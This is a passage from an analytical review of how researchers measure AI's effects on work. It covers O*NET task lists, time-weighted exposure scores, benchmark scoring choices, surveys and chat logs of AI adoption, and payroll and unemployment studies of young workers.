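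Excluding physical tasks leaves very few to test in some manual jobs. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) examines seven construction occupations and finds that 137 of their 169 O\*NET tasks involve physical movement, leaving 32 (19%) that do not. A chatbot that produced usable work on 69% of those 32 tasks and could do none of the physical ones would succeed on 13% of the whole list.

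Legal and office tasks went through the same filter, but more of them passed, including tasks that are hard for AI, because much more of that work is text. The survey's ranking of job families therefore compares a small part of some jobs with the core of others. Readers could see this if researchers published, next to each success rate, the share of the family's tasks that passed the filter, or preferably the share of working hours those tasks take up.

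### Faults in the task lists

Counting covered tasks also relies on O\*NET listing the right ones. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, point out that O\*NET's data come from small survey samples and are slow to change. Each list describes the US average for an occupation, which hides differences between cities and between well-paid and badly paid jobs.

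Other countries' lists have similar or worse limits. According to *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, China's official classification describes about 1,600 occupations but has no task statements. Researchers who wanted to test AI on a Chinese accountant's work would have to write their own task list or assume that the American one applies.

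For *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built new task lists for six occupations by interviewing workers. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 132 workers described 2,726 tasks, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements with the help of software. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all 202, though this doesn't mean they have added them to the public database. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance. Of the 202, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry.

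O\*NET has only 118 entries for these six occupations and is missing 79 tasks, but the practical difference between it and the new lists is smaller than one would expect from those counts. The researchers held back some workers' reports as a check, and the new lists covered 89% of the tasks in them, compared with 79% for O\*NET. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the new lists are 70% longer and come from the same kind of interview as the check.

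Job advertisements are a more independent check. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that the new lists matched 72.5% of the activities in job advertisements, while O\*NET matched 70.2%, so the new lists' lead nearly disappears. The new lists also matched only 75% of O\*NET's own entries, so interviews evidently miss some tasks too. Combining the two sources would probably give a better list than either.

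The kind of task missing may matter more than the number. In a post described by EconoTimes, Mercor attributes five of the new or changed tasks to AI itself. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. A benchmark based on the older lists would not test any of these tasks, which are likely to take up more of the working day as people delegate more drafting to AI.

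### How long each task takes

O\*NET records how often workers do each task but not how many hours they spend on it. *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, the source of the time estimates behind Mercor's 90% figure, fills this gap for 876 occupations with the help of a language model. It splits the time into two parts:

hours per day on a task = times per day × hours each time

The times per day come from O\*NET's worker surveys. A task that workers do daily counts as once a day, one they do several times a day as twice, and one they do hourly or more often as seven times. To estimate how long a task takes each time, the researchers show GPT-5.2 every pair of tasks from the same occupation, ask which takes longer, and turn the answers into a ranking. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find durations that follow the ranking and add up to a seven-hour working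 day. If several sets of durations fit, they choose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

The researchers first asked a model for the durations directly, but the answers added up to more hours than people work. A ranking is easier for the model to produce, but it can be too strict. For 64% of occupations, the researchers had to drop part of the ranking before they could find a solution.

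As one of three checks on the results, they looked for other sets of durations that would satisfy the same rules. The sets they found that were furthest from the published estimates differed by 1.5 hours on average across all of an occupation's tasks, and by six hours in the worst case. The paper calls the range of solutions small, but 1.5 hours is more than a fifth of a seven-hour day.

The researchers also asked 52 people in five occupations to rank their own tasks by length. They compared these rankings with the language model's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources managers, so the model and the workers put roughly 75% to 83% of task pairs in the same order. Individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking about as well, with average scores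 from 0.46 to 0.67. The model therefore judges task length about as well as a typical worker, although it did somewhat worse for lawyers (0.58 against 0.67).

Finally, they spot-checked the frequencies. By these figures, dental hygienists clean teeth about six times a day and run a community health clinic about once in a thousand days, which seems believable.

None of these checks compares the estimates with recorded hours. The workers only ranked the tasks by how long they take, and two people can agree that contracts take longer than phone calls but disagree about whether they take twice or ten times as long. All five occupations were desk jobs, so the estimates for nurses and bricklayers are less certain. Time diaries from a few hundred workers would be a much better test.

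But even rough time shares can change an occupation's measured exposure a lot. The table shows how much of each occupation's work is exposed to AI, first as a share of tasks (with core tasks counting double, as in Eloundou and colleagues' method) and then as a share of estimated time.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
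| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |

Massage therapists write treatment plans and keep records, which AI could help with, but they spend most of the day giving massages. Many of the tasks listed for actuaries involve negotiating, explaining or testifying, but actuaries spend most of their time on work AI could help with, such as calculating premiums and analysing statistics. When the researchers weighted tasks by share of working time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list. Nine of those 11 were in clerical work or customer service.

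O\*NET's core and supplemental task labels are a poor substitute for hours, since they explain only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time.

### Three scores from the same results

Weights matter just as much when researchers have tested a model on the work. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeping job might have three tasks, and the model succeeds at a task if an experienced bookkeeper would accept the result without edits.

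| Task | Success rate | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices | 80% | 60% |
| Reconciling the bank account | 50% | 30% |
| Settling disputes with suppliers | 10% | 10% |

The same results give three very different scores:

equal weights = (80% + 50% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 47%

weights by time = 0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%

all three tasks succeed = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4%

Equal weights are simple, but they make the score depend on how finely the list divides the job into tasks. If the list had separate entries for sales invoices and purchase invoices, both with an 80% success rate, the score would rise from 47% to 55% without any change in the job or the model.

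The time-weighted score comes closest to the share of the working day for which the model's output would be acceptable. The firm would save less time than this, because somebody still has to find the unacceptable output and redo it. Time weights also undervalue rare emergencies. Airline pilots spend almost no time dealing with engine failures, but a system that replaced them would need to handle those failures. O\*NET's importance ratings could partly correct for this, though the workers surveyed rate "importance" without a definition of it.

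The 4% is the chance that the model succeeds at all three tasks in a case that needs them all, assuming the successes are independent. If the model tended to succeed or fail at all three together, the figure could be as high as 10%, its success rate on the weakest task. The 64% is the relevant figure for a firm that wants to hand over some of a bookkeeper's hours, and the 4% for one that wants to leave the model in charge of the accounts.

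Published scores rarely use either of these. GDPval has the same number of tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so audio technicians count as much as software developers in its overall win-or-tie rate, even though there are far more software developers.

### Job-family scores and general capability

Testing AI on many kinds of work is expensive, and it would be unnecessary if one general score could predict all the results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested part of this idea on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. The data include 12 benchmarks, of which Zhu classes four as economic: GDPval, a test of command-line work and two tests of conversational agents. The main analysis uses 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. (A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort.)

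Zhu used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. It also tracked release date closely, so a leaderboard that mixes old and new models mostly ranks them by age. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in advance.

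Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, a small improvement but larger than expected by chance. The improvement held only for linear methods, which made the best predictions, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three factors improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks slightly more, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

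This is fairly strong evidence that a model's general ability determines most of its rank on economic benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about occupations, because none of the 12 benchmarks represents a job family. Zhu also kept three of the four economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, and acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

Wan and colleagues come closer to testing occupations. They built synthetic benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, each with 50 prompts written by GPT-5-mini. For each prompt, GPT-5-mini played a worker in the occupation and supplied a prompt that had supposedly saved nearly all the time a task takes. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked that the prompt was realistic and answerable. If it wasn't, GPT-5-mini wrote another that had supposedly saved less time. Ten models answered the prompts, and an AI judge compared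 each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

The resulting rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's rankings for the same occupations, where 1 would mean an identical order. The synthetic benchmarks matched or beat general capability benchmarks as predictors of GDPval in most comparisons. The evidence is weak because it covers only ten models. With so few, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same models appear in all of them.

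Low cost is the better argument for synthetic benchmarks. Wan and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on the requests for all 43 occupations and estimate, with limited confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000. Their method can also produce requests for nearly every occupation in O\*NET, including the hundreds with no coverage on Mercor's map. But the requests are for a chatbot that answers in text, and Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval's tasks are better for testing what leading models can do with files and tools.

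Their other results mostly support the idea of one general ability. They used real conversations with chatbots to build benchmarks for 143 work activities, such as writing computer code and developing teaching materials. In 37 of these, one model led by a statistically significant margin, and in 35 of the 37 it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Someone choosing among the ten models tested would therefore have gained little from checking the results for a particular activity.

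But a correlation between rankings shows only how similarly two tests order the models. Suppose every model's success rate is 20 percentage points lower on legal work than on office support. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, and a general score would be enough to pick the best model for both. A law firm would still need to know whether that model succeeds at legal work 40% or 60% of the time, which a general score doesn't measure. This is the main reason to test job families separately, and neither Zhu's analysis nor the correlation with GDPval weakens it.

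The synthetic benchmarks can't supply those success rates either. They measure how often a model's answer beats o3-mini's, so a higher score in nursing than in law could mean that o3-mini is worse at nursing. They do show where the choice of model matters most. The ten models differed most on giving technical guidance to other staff and much less on maintaining medical records and inventories. An office that mainly keeps records might lose little by using a cheaper model, if that model is good enough for the work.

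## Task scores beside data on AI use at work

A model can do well on clerical tasks while hardly any clerks use it. To compare capability with use, researchers have to join task scores to data about workers, and they lose some detail at every join.

### From O\*NET codes to official statistics

Every O\*NET occupation has an eight-digit code. The first six digits come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the list of occupations that US statistical agencies share. Chief executives, for example, are 11-1011.00 in O\*NET and 11-1011 in the SOC. Researchers combine the task scores for an occupation, then look up its six-digit code in the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a large survey of employers, to find how many people work in that occupation and what they earn. For hours or unemployment, they use the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey.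 Its occupation codes also derive from the SOC, according to the Census Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Classification*.

Matching the datasets merges some occupations. O\*NET's 1,016 titles include 867 SOC occupations, and the OEWS has about 830 categories. The household survey's codes are even coarser. Unionstats, a database on union membership and earnings, has a single code for astronomers and physicists and another for all psychologists.

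Merging is awkward because O\*NET doesn't record how many people work in each occupation. Chief sustainability officers have their own O\*NET entry but share an SOC code with chief executives, and nobody can weight the two task lists properly without separate headcounts. For catch-all groups such as "physical scientists, all other", official surveys count the workers but O\*NET has no full list of their tasks.

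The employment figures also rely partly on old data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates* explains that these estimates combine six rounds of data, the first from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Statisticians update the old wages and the employment totals, but the mix of occupations still partly reflects those early reports from employers. About a third of the 1.1 million sampled workplaces did not respond. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, and therefore most freelance writers and illustrators. The Bureau notes elsewhere that employers count a person who does two jobs only once, in the more skilled occupation.

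The current Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) dates from 2018 and reached the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics only with the May 2021 data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* tentatively schedules agencies to start using the next version in 2028. Until then, a job that AI has created since 2018 has no code of its own.

Other countries classify occupations differently, and matching the codes doesn't make the jobs comparable, because people with the same job title do different work in different countries. Gmyrek and Viollaz find that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations that count as highly exposed to AI. Assuming that tasks are the same everywhere therefore overstates AI's impact in those countries. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) attributes such differences partly to technology use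 and the supply of skills.

### Asking workers which tasks they use AI for

The most direct way to measure use is to ask people. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers aged 18 to 64 in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They weighted the sample to match official figures on demographics, employment and occupation.

Asking each worker about thousands of tasks would have been impractical, so workers typed in their occupation and the survey software displayed its ten most important "detailed work activities" from O\*NET. These are shorter than O\*NET's task statements, and the same activity can appear under several occupations. Workers ticked the activities they perform, 4.7 on average, and AI users then ticked those for which they regularly use generative AI. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers performing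 it who regularly use generative AI for it.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's research summary, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), gives a figure of 33% for August 2024. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Adoption is above 20% in more than 80% of occupations, but below 50% in about 60% of occupations. It is also below 50% for 97% of individual activities, and never exceeds 70% for any of them. So even in the occupations with the most users, people use AI for different parts of the job.

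The occupations at the top and bottom of the ranking are mostly unsurprising. AI adoption is 87.3% among computer and information research scientists and 5.3% among animal caretakers. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck, while about 61% of workers who read documents for technical information use it for that task.

Adoption rates for single occupations can be very noisy because the published rankings include occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 respondents, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The broad ranking is more reliable, since occupations' adoption rates correlated at about 0.8 between survey waves. The respondents come from an online panel, which could attract people who like technology, but the survey's figure for ChatGPT use closely matches one from a survey that recruited people by postal address.

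### How well exposure scores predict adoption

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with several exposure scores, including three versions of the one by Eloundou and colleagues. The version that counts only tasks a language model could speed up by itself explained less than 5% of the variation in adoption between occupations. Giving half weight to tasks that would need additional software raised this to 40%, and full weight raised it to 50%. The best predictor, at 53%, was a 2021 score by Felten and colleagues based on the abilities each occupation requires. A 2018 score for machine learning explained less than 1%.

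These results support the broader scores more than their critics might expect. The scores GPT-4 assigned in 2023, without doing any of the work, explain half the differences in AI use between occupations three years later. But the scores depend on which model assigns them. Bick and colleagues cite a replication by Yin and colleagues in which newer models, following the same method, produced notably different scores.

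Exposure scores are much worse at predicting an individual's AI use. A worker's occupation explains only about 18% of the variation in whether that worker uses AI, and the best exposure scores explain about half of that. Across pairs of workers and activities, the activity explains 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13%, but adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. Part of that increase reflects the divide between users and non-users, since people who don't use AI at work have a zero for every activity. But it also means that two people doing nearly the same work often differ more in their AI use than two activities do.

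### What chat logs add

AI companies can measure use without surveying workers by having a model sort conversations into O\*NET tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US jobs. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs. Usage on Claude's website and apps has spread out a little across tasks. The ten most common tasks there fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

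These shares are easy to mistake for adoption rates. Bick and colleagues show how they differ:

chats about a task = task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use

Suppose 40% of workers use AI for each of two tasks. One task makes up 10% of all work and takes one chat each time, and the other makes up 2% of work and takes ten. The second task will produce twice as many chats, even though the same share of workers use AI for it. Chat logs also contain no information about people who don't use the chatbot.

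Sorting the chats is the larger problem. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, using O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities, which group the detailed ones. The Microsoft logs come from a study of the company's Copilot assistant by Tomlinson and colleagues. The table shows the most common activity in each source.

| Activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation includes it |
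|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information from paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organisational operations or procedures | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The first four columns of figures are shares of all AI use in each source. The logs differ from the survey and from one another, and no two sources have a correlation above 0.4. Grouping the activities into nine broad categories raises the correlation with the survey to nearly 0.6 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs, but Microsoft's stays at 0.2.

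Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing context. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a research project, the correct O\*NET category is "Research topics in area of expertise." A classifier given only the chat will probably label it "Analyze data to identify trends," which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors. Classifiers therefore put chats from many occupations under generic activities such as editing and gathering information. Anyone who then uses O\*NET to convert activities into occupations will assign the professor's chat to the wrong occupation.

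Managers make up 23% of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things, such as writing or coding. If so, a log-based score for management misses most of what managers do with AI.

The criticism has limits. The comparison uses Anthropic data from March 2025, and OpenAI counts each message as a chat while the other two companies count whole conversations, so some of the disagreement has nothing to do with classification. People may also mostly want help with editing, as the logs suggest, but O\*NET includes editing in larger duties such as preparing reports instead of listing it separately. And logs record what people did, whereas surveys rely on what they notice and remember. A worker who accepts an automatic writing suggestion may not think of it as using AI.

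### Measured success and actual use

Comparing measured success rates with adoption for each task would test more directly whether capability predicts use. Bick and colleagues tested only exposure scores. The table roughly compares success rates from the MIT FutureTech survey by Mertens and colleagues with adoption rates for some occupations in the same job families. An answer counts as a success if an experienced worker found it usable without edits.

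| Job family | Success rate | Share of workers using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | Software developers 78.8%, computer programmers 81.2% |
| Management | 56.0% | Chief executives 79.7% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | Customer service representatives 30.1%, receptionists 7.6% |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 64.9% | Licensed practical nurses 10.4% |
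| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 69.0% | General maintenance workers 11.2%, computer and office machine repairers 75.7% |

If anything, AI use is lower in the job families where models have higher success rates. This doesn't show that success reduces use, because the occupations come from Bick and colleagues' lists of extreme cases, and the success rates cover only text-based tasks that the models did without tools. But the comparison does show that a job family's success rate is not a reliable forecast of its adoption. Both surveys use O\*NET, so researchers could match them far more precisely.

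Anthropic's January 2026 report combines success and use differently. It estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting the tasks that appear in Anthropic's logs by importance and success rate. Claude itself judges success from the transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). This method can't test whether capability leads to use, because a task that nobody brings to Claude has no success rate. Data entry keyers are among the occupations where Claude appears proficient in large parts of the job, but only 26.7% of them use generative AI at work, according to Bick and colleagues.

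Wan and colleagues simulate workers to avoid the problem of missing tasks. A language model plays a worker doing a task with a chatbot, lists the steps and estimates the time saved on each. By these estimates, current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. Of the tasks with large predicted savings, 79% have low usage in Anthropic's data.

That figure is weaker evidence of untapped potential than it seems. The savings are simulated, and Claude is only one of several popular chatbots. Anthropic's January data also include usage figures for only 17.2% of all O\*NET tasks, so one would expect almost any selection of tasks to have a high share with low usage.

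### Why workers leave able models unused

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as a simple decision in which a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain outweighs the burden of adopting it. Some burdens come with the task, such as rules on confidential data, and others with the worker, such as having to learn the tool. To see where these burdens might be high, they used Eloundou and colleagues' broadest exposure score to predict each occupation's adoption rate and looked for occupations where the prediction was far off.

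| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

The survey didn't ask people why they avoid AI, so the explanations are Bick and colleagues' inferences. For the first three occupations, they suggest privacy rules, standardised procedures, weak incentives and limited technical skills. Teachers and chief executives have more freedom to decide how they work. That seems plausible, although the rate for construction equipment operators is oddly high, and I expect a larger sample would lower it.

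The figures for single activities are consistent with regulation and liability holding back AI use. Only 7.9% of workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do it, against a predicted 27.6%, and 4.9% of those who prescribe treatments use AI for that, against a predicted 25.5%. A wrong prescription can kill someone, and the prescriber is responsible for it regardless of the chatbot's output. Despite the legal risk, about half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI for it, nearly twice the predicted share, perhaps because they can look up a case before relying on it.

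Lack of integration with workplace systems is a separate obstacle, which self-contained test tasks avoid. A chatbot can't move an appointment without access to the clinic's booking system, even if it writes the confirmation well. In Wan and colleagues' simulations, privacy and proprietary systems were the main barriers to saving more time, apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work.

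Using AI takes time as well as a subscription fee, because somebody has to write the request and check the answer. In OpenAI's GDPval calculations, the checking cancelled out any saving from the weakest model. Lindenlaub and colleagues similarly argue, in a German study cited by Bick and colleagues, that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI may not use it because they are still more productive without it or because it costs too much to use.

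Habit may matter as much as any of these. If learning a tool takes five hours and saves ten minutes a week, a worker needs 30 weeks to recover that time, and many won't bother. Once they have learned it for one task, trying it on another takes little extra effort. Bick and colleagues find that people who used AI six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more activities than newer users. Workers are also more likely to use AI for a given activity, and to use it at home, if AI is popular for their other activities.

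This evidence for learning is only suggestive. Early users may simply be keener on technology. The result for workers' other activities holds when Bick and colleagues compare people within broad occupational groups, but they acknowledge that the estimate is too imprecise to be useful within detailed occupations.

Employers can also automate tasks even where few workers use AI themselves. If a company installs an AI system to answer customers' calls, its customer service representatives may truthfully say they don't use AI, even though the system now does part of their old job. Worker surveys and consumer chatbot logs may not capture this kind of automation.

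## Task scores beside employment, wages and productivity

Employment statistics count workers regardless of who operates the AI, so they can capture automation that surveys of AI use miss. Several groups of economists have looked for AI's effects in these statistics and found a marked fall in employment among young Americans in some occupations, but little else.

### Young workers on US payrolls

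The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time staff each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure scores GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

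Total employment reveals little. It grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is the shortfall compared with keeping pace:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%.

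The paper's headline figure rose from 13% to 16% to 19% in successive versions, which exaggerates the change. The first two figures came from regressions that adjust for shocks to individual firms, while the third is the simple comparison above. That comparison already showed a gap of 15% in July 2025.

Employment among young people has fallen mostly because employers have hired fewer of them, rather than dismissed more. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and it doesn't appear where they mainly work through tasks with it. Base pay has hardly diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but the pay data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the income in some of the most exposed jobs.

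### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Several things besides AI have affected office jobs since 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and attributes the decline to interest rates. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also cites over-hiring during the pandemic and the spread of remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff. It finds the timing surprising for an effect of AI, since the models of 2022 could do so little.

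Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 (4.1) |
| Remote work | 15.2 (4.6) |
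| Share of graduates | 9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | 8.0 (5.7) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap as measured here, but the measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may be a poor fit for office jobs. Education explains about half of the gap. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

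The education result is hard to interpret. AI may be best at knowledge learned from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. In occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which favours the AI explanation.

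Over-hiring explains part of the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. If the fall had only corrected for over-hiring, it should have ended in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level, but it continued for more than three years.

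In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 when the fullest set of controls is used. The lab thinks other factors probably caused the earlier part, so a comparison that starts in November 2022 probably includes a year or more of decline that AI didn't cause.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey figure could easily be zero. The two sources nearly match in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure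 is therefore decent evidence about large white-collar employers but not about the whole country.

### Danish workers who use AI and those who don't

Exposed occupations differ from other occupations in many ways, so a better comparison is between people in the same occupation who do and don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could make that comparison because Statistics Denmark links survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support specialists and legal professionals. They used a difference-in-differences method:

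effect of AI use = change in users' earnings − change in similar non-users' earnings

If earnings rose by 8% in both groups, the estimated effect is zero, whatever the two groups earned to begin with. The estimates for earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result also held for people who use chatbots daily and for those who report large productivity gains. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

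Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others. This counts against the idea that AI caused the American decline, because employers who encourage chatbot use would presumably have been the first to need fewer junior workers.

Different dates may explain part of the conflict. The Danish records end in December 2024, while the American payrolls run to June 2026, and models improved a great deal in between. The Danish method also can't detect an effect that reaches adopters and non-adopters equally. If employers everywhere hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since young people's employment in exposed jobs fell most in the states that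 use Claude most. But those states may also have unusual industries, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of firms would be.

AI did change what Danish workers do. About 85% of chatbot users spent at least some of the time they saved on other work tasks. Some also took on new tasks because of AI, and 35% of these tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. A model that drafts more letters successfully may therefore create some work for the people who check them. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Among those who did, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

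### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated use gets full weight, while use in which a person works alongside Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take. In computing, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure is only 33%.

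Anthropic used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment in the 30% who have no observed exposure. The difference has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a white-collar recession but not a small rise. SIEPR used a different exposure score and found much the same. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

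Unemployment figures by occupation can miss people who never got their first job, because they have no previous occupation to report. Anthropic therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. They entered exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while older workers showed no such fall. The result is only just statistically significant, but it is consistent with the payroll data.

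Anthropic's exposure measure relies on chat logs, as do the payroll study's results about the occupations in which workers hand whole tasks to AI. Bick and colleagues think exposure measures based on such logs are likely to be inaccurate, because chats are hard to match to occupations. The payroll study's main result doesn't rely on chat logs, and it also holds for several other exposure scores.

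The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the mix should be changing unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, an article by members of the Yale team, reports that the mix was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to about August 2025.

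This result conflicts less with the fall in young people's employment than it seems. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in the number of young workers in those groups is about 0.5% of total employment (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11). A change that small could easily go unnoticed in the national mix of occupations, even though it matters a lot to people leaving college.

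### What the studies use to measure AI

None of these studies uses the results of a test in which somebody gave models the work and graded it.

| Study | Data run to | Comparison | Measure of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Exposure scores; Claude logs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | AI users and non-users, and their workplaces | Reported use, in occupations chosen by exposure score |
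| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Most exposed workers and those with no exposure | Exposure scores combined with Claude logs |
| Yale Budget Lab | About August 2025 | The occupational mix over time | None needed for the mix itself |

A Microsoft score that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use as one of their alternatives comes closest to measuring performance. It takes into account how often Microsoft's Copilot assistant succeeded in real conversations. But people choose what to ask Copilot, so the score isn't based on a fair sample of any occupation's tasks.

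Exposure scores stay the same when models improve, so they can show that employment fell in exposed occupations, but not whether it fell after AI became good enough to do the work. Economists could test this with success rates measured every few months, by comparing changes in employment between occupations where AI improved quickly and those where it improved slowly.

Nobody has yet compared occupations' task scores with their employment, wages and productivity. The MIT FutureTech survey has too few ratings per occupation for more than a rough comparison. A useful one would need many more ratings, as well as the share of working hours spent on the rated tasks.

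### Why better AI need not mean fewer jobs

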